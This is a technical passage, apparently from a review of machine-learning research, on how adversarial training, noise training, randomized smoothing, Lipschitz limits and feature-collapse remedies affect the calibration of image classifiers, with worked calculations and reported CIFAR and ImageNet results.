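Defenders of these methods can argue that accuracy matters more than calibration, and the accuracy gains are large. Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 52.8% without using any labels. An application that always acts on the top answer, such as one that sorts a photo album, benefits from the higher accuracy and is not harmed by overconfidence.

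The reply is weaker when a user can decline to act on a doubtful answer. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and asking a person carries a loss of 0.2. One network is right 70% of the time and is calibrated, with a confidence of 0.95 on half the images and 0.45 on the other half. If its user acts on the first half and asks about the second, the expected loss is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.125$ per image. Another network is right 80% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, so its user never asks and has an expected loss of 0.2 per image. The more accurate network is the better choice only if the loss from asking is greater than 0.35.

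Correcting a model's confidence after training usually requires labels, which are scarce in semi-supervised learning and unavailable in test-time adaptation. It also comes too late to exclude pseudo-labels that were accepted during training because the model was overconfident. However, engineers often do not have to choose between accuracy and calibration. Mishra and colleagues' penalty usually improved both, and adding COME to Tent improved both accuracy and ranking.

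Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used SAR, a variant of entropy minimisation designed to be more stable, to adapt a network to 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting it. The network's accuracy fell to 0.1% by the tenth corruption and averaged 30.4%, compared with 39.8% for the unadapted network. On images with heavy artificial snow, Tent cut accuracy from 24.5% to 10.5%. An engineer without labels would have seen the network's confidence rise during this failure, just as it does when adaptation succeeds.

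## Adversarial and noise training

Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation raise confidence because their targets come from the network's own answers. Adversarial training keeps the true labels but changes the images. It searches for the small alteration to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Engineers use it to defend against attackers, who can often change a network's answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

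### Adversarial training and TRADES

Let $\delta$ be an alteration of image $x$ with true label $y$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Adversarial training looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst alteration within the limit, and training lowers the average of these worst cases. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

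1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and take a small step that raises it.
3. Trim any pixel change that exceeds $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat, often 10 to 40 times, and train on the resulting image with its true label.

TRADES, a variant from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

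TRADES uses the general objective of stability training, with an attack in place of random noise. Adversarial training gives every altered copy a hard target, the true class, whereas TRADES only requires the model's probabilities for the altered copy to match those for the original.

Keeping the true labels does not guarantee correct confidence, because the attack depends on the label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, analyse a case with two images from different classes that lie exactly $\epsilon$ apart. If one is a husky, which appears 70% of the time, and the other is a wolf, an ordinary network can learn to classify both perfectly. Under adversarial training, an attack can turn either image into the other, and the worst-case loss is lowest when the network predicts "husky" with a confidence of 0.7 on both. Its ECE is then zero, but it misclassifies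 every wolf, the same problem as with the network that could not tell a 6 from a 9.

### Why robust networks may be less confident

Noise training adds random noise to each image and keeps the label. To calculate its effect on confidence in a simple case, suppose each image is a single number, +1 for huskies and −1 for wolves. Both are equally common, and training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a noisy value $v$, the odds of a husky are $e^{2v}$ to 1, so the correct confidence at $v = 1$ is 0.88. A network that learns these odds is calibrated on noisy images, where its accuracy and average confidence are both 84%.

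But a clean husky also has the value 1. The network classifies every clean image correctly with a confidence of 0.88, so it is underconfident by 0.12. If it had trained with half as much noise, its confidence on clean images would be 0.9997 and the underconfidence would nearly disappear. Noise training calibrates a network for the noise it trained on, so the network is likely to be somewhat underconfident on cleaner images.

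Adversarial training gives different results on the same numbers. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, attacked huskies stay at or above 0.5 and attacked wolves at or below −0.5. The value still determines the label, so a flexible network can reach full confidence. If $\epsilon$ is greater than 1, an attack can give huskies and wolves the same value, and the worst-case loss is lowest when the network predicts 50/50 on the values they share.

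The changes that researchers allow to photographs, often about 3% of the brightness range, are too small to turn a husky into a wolf, so overlap between classes cannot explain much of robust networks' lower confidence. A more likely reason is that training only partly succeeds. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) lists a TRADES network that classifies 85% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 53% under attack. If a network also misclassifies many attacked training images, log loss penalises high confidence on them, and some of the resulting lower confidence may carry over to clean images. If the TRADES network had a confidence of 53% on every image, it would be underconfident by 32 percentage points on clean images.

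### Easily attacked inputs

The case that robustness and calibration go together rests partly on a study of ordinary networks by Qin, Wang and colleagues, *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They attacked every test image of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They then sorted each dataset's images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack.

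Accuracy and confidence were both higher for images that were harder to attack, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack, though predictions for the most easily attacked ImageNet images were fairly well calibrated. Predictions for easily attacked images also varied most across five training runs, so predictions that were unstable under small alterations to the image tended to be unstable under retraining too.

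An easily attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a network ought to be unsure. Qin and colleagues used this to decide how far to soften each training target:

1. Attack the training images and a separate validation set, and sort each into ten groups by how large an alteration they withstand.
2. Begin with ordinary targets of 1 for the true class.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare average confidence with accuracy in each validation group.
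4. Adjust the target $t_r$ for training group $r$ by a small fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r).$$

If confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.70 and $\alpha$ is 0.005, the target falls by 0.001 in one pass. Targets stay close to 1 for groups with little overconfidence. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
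| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing, same for all images | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive targets, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| Adaptive targets, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Ensemble of four ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |

Sorting images by ease of attack helped most on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE averaged 16.7% for an ordinary network, 9.6% with one adaptive target for all images, and 6.4% with ten. The variance of predictions between training runs fell by about half. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ECE was 14.0% with temperature scaling, 14.2% with the standard version of the method, and 13.2% with a more compute-intensive version that repeated the attacks during training. On ImageNet-C, an ensemble of five ordinary networks had an ECE of 4.2%, against 6.9% for a single network with ten adaptive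 targets.

These results don't show that adversarial training improves calibration. Qin and colleagues measured which inputs are hard to calibrate, and their remedy lowers the training target for images that are easy to attack. Adversarial training instead alters those images and keeps the target at 1.

An ensemble of several of their calibrated networks was underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence. Adjusting the targets based on the whole ensemble's confidence avoided this and cut ECE to 4.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 4.0% on ImageNet-C.

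### Lower confidence and better calibration

To study adversarial training, Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking, with an ordinary network of the same design. The robust networks were generally less confident, especially in their wrong answers.

That is weaker evidence of calibration than it sounds, because the study defines overconfidence, $o$, as the average confidence in wrong answers and underconfidence, $u$, as the average shortfall from full confidence in right answers. Grabinski and colleagues consider zero ideal for both, but a calibrated network can reach zero on either only if every answer is right. For example, a network that is right on 75 of 100 answers given at confidence 0.75 and on 60 of 100 given at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, yet its average confidence in wrong answers is 0.66.

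The two quantities are related to the signed calibration error by

$$G = \Pr(\text{wrong})\, o - \Pr(\text{right})\, u.$$

Lowering confidence in either right or wrong answers reduces $G$, and once $G$ is below zero, any further fall makes the network more underconfident. A robust network makes more mistakes on clean images, so its confidence must be lower for it to stay calibrated. The TRADES network was right on 85% of clean images and its ordinary counterpart on 95%, so the TRADES network's average confidence should be ten points lower.

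Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be ordinary ECE. Most of the ordinary networks were right on about 95% of test images, so even full confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.05. An ECE of 0.67 at that accuracy would need an average confidence of about 0.28, and the same study shows that these networks are highly confident. The paper's formula has an adjustable exponent, and a high value gives most weight to the worst bins. The exponent would have to be at least 7.5 to produce 0.67 from overconfidence at 95% accuracy. Whatever the cause, the two means cannot be used to judge how much adversarial training changes ECE.

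Adversarial training made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones under the attack it prepares for, and slightly worse on clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary WideResNet had an AUROC of 0.93 for this task, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for two robust versions. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary network's AUROC fell to 0.28, meaning its confidence was usually higher on wrong answers than on right ones, while the robust versions scored 0.96 and 0.98. Grabinski and colleagues say that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data, but their title omits this qualification.

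A network's design can affect its confidence as much as its training does. Two robust networks, one with normalised internal features and the other an ensemble, had unusually low confidence in both right and wrong answers, and so did their ordinary counterparts.

### Measurements on newer networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 image classifiers on ImageNet. For 11 pairs of networks, they compared ordinary with adversarial training:

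| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 82% | 74% |
| Share of that accuracy kept under attack | 12% | 52% |
| Combined calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The calibration measure combines ECE with an error averaged over all 1,000 classes. Most classes get almost no probability for any given image, so the measure's values are much smaller than ECE. The measure rose by about a fifth after adversarial training, but the evidence for that rise is weak, since a difference this large would arise by chance in more than one comparison in ten. Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error.

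They reproduced the older result on older networks. On three residual networks like those Grabinski and colleagues used for ImageNet, average ECE was 0.27 with ordinary training and 0.09 with adversarial training. The 0.27 is again puzzlingly high. An ordinary ResNet-50 is right on 76% of ImageNet, so overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 0.24.

Nine of the 11 pairs used newer designs, such as ConvNeXt and Vision Transformers. Hekler and colleagues found that recent networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet. If adversarial training lowers confidence relative to accuracy, it would improve calibration in older, overconfident networks and worsen it in newer ones. That would reconcile the two studies, but Hesse and colleagues could not test this explanation because their measure doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The older claim that adversarial training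 improves calibration now holds at most for particular families of networks.

### Targets that fade with distance

Stutz and colleagues object to the high confidence that adversarial training requires on altered images. A network can learn to be confident everywhere within $\epsilon$ of its training images, but the training doesn't specify how confident it should be farther away. Extending high confidence outwards makes no sense, because an image far enough from one of a husky may show a wolf or no animal at all. They argue that this is why attackers can find successful alterations just beyond the training limit, or within limits based on a different measure of distance.

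Their remedy gives up stability on purpose. Confidence should be high on the original image and fall to an equal probability for every class by the time the alteration reaches $\epsilon$. Low confidence is easier to continue outwards, since a uniform prediction is reasonable for an input unlike anything in training. The method changes adversarial training in three ways:

1. The attack looks for the alteration that gives a wrong class the highest confidence, instead of the one that most lowers confidence in the right class.
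2. The target for the altered image mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, in proportions that depend on the size of the alteration:

$$\lambda\,\text{(true label)} + (1-\lambda)\,\tfrac1K, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}.$$

3. In use, the network rejects any image whose confidence is below a threshold.

Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with ordinary labels. The target probability for the true class falls steeply as the alteration grows. With ten classes, it is 1 for the original image, 0.41 when the alteration is a tenth of $\epsilon$, and 0.10, no more than for any other class, at half of $\epsilon$.

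Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold to reject at most 1% of its right answers on clean images. The first column of results in the next table gives the error rate on clean images before any rejection. The next three columns give, among images that an attacker can alter without rejection, the percentage for which at least one accepted alteration leads to a wrong answer. For attacks that start from random noise, the last column gives the percentage that the network accepts. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

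| Dataset and training | Clean error | Limit used in training | Twice that limit | Limit on total squared change | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 3.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 |
| SVHN, fading targets | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
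| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fading targets | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

The results on SVHN fit the argument well. On CIFAR-10, fading targets helped against noise and against attacks under a different kind of limit, but hardly at all when the attacker could make changes twice as large. TRADES did better against these larger changes and at the training limit, although it used a network with about ten times as many weights. Fading targets reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images much less than either of the other defences did.

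The method's name suggests calibrated confidence, but its targets depend on distance from a training image, not on how often the answer is right. Stutz and colleagues prove that fading targets allow the network to classify both the husky and the wolf correctly when the two lie $\epsilon$ apart. On the husky, 70% of the training weight has the target "husky" and 30%, from attacked wolves, has the target 50/50. The best confidence on the husky is therefore $0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85$, and the same calculation gives 0.65 on the wolf. Since the network always classifies both correctly, it is underconfident on both.

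Qin and colleagues later measured the method's ECE with a smaller $\epsilon$. It was 2.37% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.11% for ordinary training. Low confidence on altered images made attacks easier to reject but did not make confidence on clean images more accurate.

### Attacks on confidence

Most tests of robustness count how often an attack changes the answer, but an attacker can target the probabilities instead. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce calibration on perturbed inputs. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), when attacks targeted the entropy of the predictions, an adversarially trained network had lower accuracy and higher log loss than an undefended one at every attack strength, even though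 it was robust to standard attacks.

Attacks can also expose underconfidence. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) generate examples on which a network is underconfident and add them to training alongside ordinary adversarial examples. They argue that researchers have rarely studied underconfidence. Their approach makes sense if adversarial training alone makes networks underconfident.

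High confidence can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Many attacks work by trying small changes and keeping those that lower the probability of the current answer. Suppose a change reduces the leading logit's advantage over its only rival by 1. If the advantage was 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which is easy to detect. If the advantage was 20, the probability falls by only about four billionths, so the attack gets almost no signal to follow and may miss a change that would alter the answer.

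Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that badly miscalibrated confidence can make text classifiers look more robust than they are. Extremely overconfident classifiers appeared up to three times as robust as the baseline, and extremely underconfident ones could also look more robust. Some had become overconfident by accident, through a gradient-rescaling step in an existing adversarial training method. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the researchers corrected the classifiers' confidence with temperature scaling before the attack. Temperature scaling does not change any answer, so the gain could not have come from more stable answers.

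They recommend that evaluators adjust the temperature in every robustness test. The problem also affects studies that correlate robustness with calibration, because an attack that fails for lack of signal makes a badly calibrated network count as robust. Stutz and colleagues found that the strength of the test matters greatly. The best single attack run against their SVHN network produced an error rate of 23.6%, while the worst case over 84 runs of seven attacks was 39.1%.

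### Randomized smoothing

Failed attacks can never prove that a network is robust. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee by using noise at prediction time as well as in training. (Networks with a limited slope provide one without sampling.) The procedure is simple:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. Classify every copy with the same network.
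3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

Let $p$ be the true share of votes for the winning class, and suppose it is above one half. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, that share cannot fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big).$$

The vote share stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no alteration smaller than this bound can change the answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a vote share of 0.7 guarantees the answer up to a distance of 0.26, and a share of 0.99 guarantees it up to 1.16. In practice, engineers estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies and use a cautious lower limit.

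Larger guarantees require more agreement between noisy copies, so engineers often train the network with a consistency loss. If $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are its probability vectors for $m$ noisy copies and $\bar p$ is their average, one form of the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_j).$$

Like other KL penalties, this one does not reward high confidence by itself. Votes, however, record only which class had the highest probability. If every noisy copy of a photograph gets a probability of 0.55 for "husky" and 0.45 for "wolf", all the copies vote "husky" and the vote share is 1.

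If the network is right on 55% of such photographs, its average probability of 0.55 is calibrated. Someone who read the vote share as confidence would see certainty in answers that are wrong 45% of the time. The guaranteed distance would also be large, because it depends only on the votes. Evaluators of smoothed networks therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both right and guaranteed up to a given distance. Certified accuracy does not count stable wrong answers as successes, but it does not measure calibration.

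## Limits on how sharply a network may respond

Randomized smoothing must classify many noisy copies of an input before it can guarantee an answer. If a network's output can't change quickly anywhere, a single prediction is enough for a guarantee. But this limit also restricts how confident the network can be.

### The Lipschitz constant and the cap on confidence

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number $L$ for which every pair of inputs satisfies

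$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of logits, and both distances are Euclidean. With $L = 1$, moving an image by a distance of 0.5 moves the logits by at most 0.5.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so engineers limit each layer's constant and multiply the limits to get an upper bound for the whole network. A weight matrix can stretch a distance by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value). Spectral normalisation divides the weights by that norm, which gives the layer a constant of 1.

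The answer changes only when a rival class's logit overtakes the leading one. The gap between two logits closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the logit vector moves a distance $d$, each of the two changes by $d/\sqrt2$ and the gap by $\sqrt2\,d$. A network whose top logit leads by a margin $M$ therefore keeps its answer under every alteration smaller than the certified radius

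$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The cap on confidence follows from the same calculation. On the decision boundary between two classes the gap is zero, so at a distance $r$ from the boundary it is at most $\sqrt2\,L\,r$. Softmax then gives

$$c \le \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\sqrt2\,L\,r)}.$$

| Lipschitz constant | Highest confidence at distance 0.1 | Highest confidence at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 67% |
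| 4 | 64% | 94% |
| 32 | 98.9% | above 99.99% |

The cap still holds with more than two classes, because the additional classes can only take probability away. Suppose every photograph of a husky or a wolf lies 0.5 from the boundary and the network classifies all of them correctly. With $L = 1$, the network is underconfident by at least 33 percentage points, and further training under that limit cannot change this. A loose limit doesn't force the network to be underconfident, but it also does little to prevent overconfidence.

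### Choosing the limit by calibration

Temperature scaling divides the logits by $T$, which also divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$. It would be natural to expect a smaller constant to make the network more robust, but the margin shrinks by the same factor:

$$\frac{M/T}{\sqrt2\,(L/T)} = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Temperature scaling can therefore correct the confidence of such a network without changing its certified radius. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes a similar effect during training, where multiplying the network's score by a constant inside the log loss is equivalent to raising its Lipschitz constant by that factor.

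Training under a different limit changes robustness, because the network learns different features. Chiron and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with $L = 1$. It was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of about 40%, and multiplying its logits by 1.85 after training calibrated it best. Among networks trained under different fixed limits, however, the best calibrated had a limit of about 32. Most of the difference between 1.85 and 32 probably arises because the network with the looser limit was right 87% of the time, so it needed much higher confidence to be calibrated.

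Since the right limit can't be read off a finished network, their method, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), adjusts it during training:

1. Train for one pass through 90% of the training data under the current limit $L$.
2. Fit a temperature $T$ to the remaining 10%.
3. Replace $L$ with $L/T$. Overconfidence gives $T > 1$ and tightens the limit, and underconfidence loosens it.
4. Repeat until $L$ varies by less than 0.1% over 30 passes.
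5. Fix $L$, return the held-out 10% to the training data and train for another 100 passes.

An untrained network has low confidence, so $L$ first rises quickly, then falls once the network starts to be overconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values of $L$ from 0.01 to 10 led to final limits within 3% of one another. Chiron and colleagues prove that at least one limit exists at which the best temperature is 1, but not that there is only one. The proof assumes that the best temperature changes continuously with $L$, and that it is below 1 for some small limit and above 1 for some larger one. Even at a limit where the best temperature is 1, the network can be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

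The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. Attacks could move an image by up to 0.5, while certified accuracy uses a distance of 0.14.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 4.7 | +4.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0 | 7.7 | +7.6 | 61.9 | none |
| $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 23.0 | −23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
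| $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 13.5 | −13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| $L = 16$ | 85.5 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 1.6 | +1.5 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6 | 5.5 | +5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with a larger required margin | 76.9 | 1.2 | +0.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Across the fixed limits, the networks went from underconfident to overconfident, as expected. The network with the tightest limit was not the most robust, because robustness counts only on images the network classifies correctly. Adversarial training lowered average confidence by about three points compared with ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy by six, so overconfidence grew.

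LiST had the lowest ECE, but it used held-out labels to set its limit, while none of the other networks received temperature scaling. In Horowitz and Gal's experiments, temperature scaling lowered an ordinary network's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.64%. Chiron and colleagues also regard the calibrated limit as a principled balance between accuracy and robustness. Their own equation weakens that claim, because an engineer who prefers the greater certified accuracy of $L = 4$ can train with that limit and correct the confidence afterwards without losing any of the guarantee.

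LiST, in the last row of the table, is another way to choose a balance. During training, it subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's logit, so that logit has to exceed the others by more to reach the same loss. The feedback on $L$ keeps the confidence calibrated.

LiST also worked on harder datasets, though at much lower accuracy:

| Dataset | Final $L$ | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
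|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 41.5 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0 | 57.3 | 1.6 | 21.3 | 10.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.7 | 42.8 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 12.9 |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 34.5% in one table and 25.8% in the other, for nearly the same final limit. Small differences in certified accuracy between methods therefore mean little. Returning the held-out data to training raised accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.52 points.

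The limit that gave calibrated confidence on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.7 to 5.2 when the network was trained on 1,000 images instead of 50,000. Chiron and colleagues attribute this to a simpler task, but the classes and test images were the same. A likelier reason is that accuracy fell to 53%, so calibration required lower confidence. The right limit also depends on the network's design, the optimiser and the image alterations used in training, so engineers can't carry it over between projects.

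### A penalty instead of a fixed limit

An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\|f\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\|f\|$ measures the function's size and, in many models, its roughness. This discourages complicated functions without forbidding them. Fujisawa and Futami (2025) prove in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* that training with this penalty can keep calibration error small without any later correction.

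Their measure avoids the bins of ECE. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ and a predicted probability $p(x)$, the smooth calibration error is

$$\max_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[h(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\big],$$

where $h$ takes values between −1 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The function $h$ looks for ranges of predictions that are systematically too high or too low, and it must change gradually from one prediction to the next. Tiny changes in the forecasts therefore hardly affect the result.

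For squared error plus the penalty, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most

$$\sqrt{\lambda + \text{optimisation error}},$$

where the optimisation error is how far the training loss remains above its minimum. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and complete optimisation, the limit is 0.01. The proof supposes that a gradual adjustment of the predictions could reduce the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If the adjusted predictor belongs to the class of functions that training searches, its penalty can be at most $\lambda$ higher, so its total loss would be lower. Training would then have found a better function than its supposed best one, which is a contradiction. A large calibration error always leaves room for such an adjustment, so the error must be small.

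The result requires a two-class problem and a function class that contains every such adjusted predictor. Fujisawa and Futami study kernel models, which predict from an input's similarity to each training example. The second condition holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity measure, when the input is a single number, as when an engineer fits a correction to another model's confidence. It fails for the Laplace kernel when the input has several numbers, and for the Gaussian kernel. For those cases they prove a weaker guarantee that improves more slowly with data. Neither result covers deep networks.

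On training data, a weaker penalty gives a stronger guarantee. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the guarantee allows an error of 0.5, which is consistent with the underconfidence of tightly limited networks. On new data, the guarantee includes another term that grows with the richness of the function class, and a weaker penalty allows richer functions. The engineer must therefore balance oversmoothing against noise, as when choosing the bandwidth in kernel regression.

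### Feature collapse

All these results concern inputs like those in training. A network in use also receives unfamiliar inputs, and limiting how sharply it responds does not ensure that it will detect them. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a mouse. Early layers still represent the mouse differently from a cat, but the difference may have disappeared by the last layer because it did not help separate cats from dogs. In that case, the network classifies the mouse as a cat, with the same confidence it would have for a real cat.

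This is feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs the same internal representation, or features. It resembles the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues exploited. It also causes methods that judge uncertainty by distance to fail, because they compare a new input's features with those of the training examples and treat a large distance as a sign of unfamiliarity. If the mouse has the same features as the training cats, its distance from them is zero, and the method treats it as familiar.

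A network that gives every image the same features has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies any upper limit. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) therefore asks for a lower limit as well. For features $h(x)$, the two-sided condition is

$$K_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; K_2\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad K_1 > 0.$$

The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps the features of similar inputs close together, so that the network can generalise. With a lower limit of $K_1 = 0.5$ and an upper limit of $K_2 = 2$, two images 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart.

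Engineers usually try to meet the condition with residual layers, which add their input to a learned change, $x + g(x)$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $s$ below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between $1-s$ and $1+s$. Spectral normalisation controls $s$, but the limits multiply across layers. With $s = 0.5$, ten layers guarantee only a factor between about 0.001 and 58, so different inputs can't map to the same output but can still end up very close together.

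### Do two-sided limits help?

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues report some of the best results in favour of such limits. They trained a residual network with spectral normalisation, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. They used the density of these distributions at a new image's features to measure how familiar the image was, and the entropy of the softmax output to measure how ambiguous it was. Feature density distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographed house numbers with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. An ensemble of five networks reached 97.7% but needed much more computation.

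ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.85% with and without the two-sided method, so recognising unfamiliar images better did not make confidence on familiar ones more accurate. The comparison changes both the training and the measure of uncertainty, so it can't show how much of the gain in recognising unfamiliar images came from spectral normalisation.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, find that the usual argument from spectral normalisation to a two-sided limit needs conditions that practical networks don't meet. They prove that, under mild conditions, a lower limit still holds for the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. This might explain why the method works in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will respond to differences in fine detail.

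Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested methods of this type on images that moved gradually away from the training data. The methods were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poorly calibrated under the gradual shifts, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tests spectral normalisation more cleanly, because it keeps the network's basic architecture and adds first spectral normalisation and then a residual connection. The network learned five CIFAR-10 classes. With both additions, one type of ensemble's score for detecting house numbers rose from 0.544 to 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. A different score, which used no labels, still wrongly ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training classes.

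Some researchers want to drop the two-sided condition. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, note that distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two pictures differ in meaning, so preserving it may keep the wrong distinctions. They instead compare features with a set of learned reference points. In a small example with two classes, their network and an ordinary one were both about 99% accurate, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed that the ordinary network's features for the two classes overlapped.

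Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, go further and argue that a small Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse. They cite a theorem that for Gaussian inputs, a function with a smaller constant has outputs packed more tightly around their average. The theorem is true but doesn't establish collapse. Dividing every feature by 100 makes the constant 100 times smaller and packs the features together, but inputs that had different features still do, and the relative distances between those features don't change.

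Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid constrained training altogether. Their method looks for a layer where collapse has not yet happened:

1. At each layer of a finished network, measure how much of the variation in features lies within classes. A share below 20% counts as collapse.
2. Measure how accurately that layer's features classify images by the nearest class average.
3. Choose the most accurate layer that has not collapsed.
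4. Compress its features and fit a simple probabilistic classifier to them.

They call the result a probabilistic skip connection because it bypasses the later layers. The table compares it with spectral normalisation for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.150 | 2.3% |
| With spectral normalisation | 96.0% | 0.153 | 2.2% |
| With skip connection | 95.8% | 0.136 | 0.5% |

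Spectral normalisation hardly changed calibration. The skip connection improved it, but also replaces the output layer with one that allows for uncertainty in its own weights, so the gain may come more from the new classifier than from the earlier features. A comparison with temperature scaling would help to separate these two effects. Mukhoti and colleagues' ordinary network of the same design was already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.85%.

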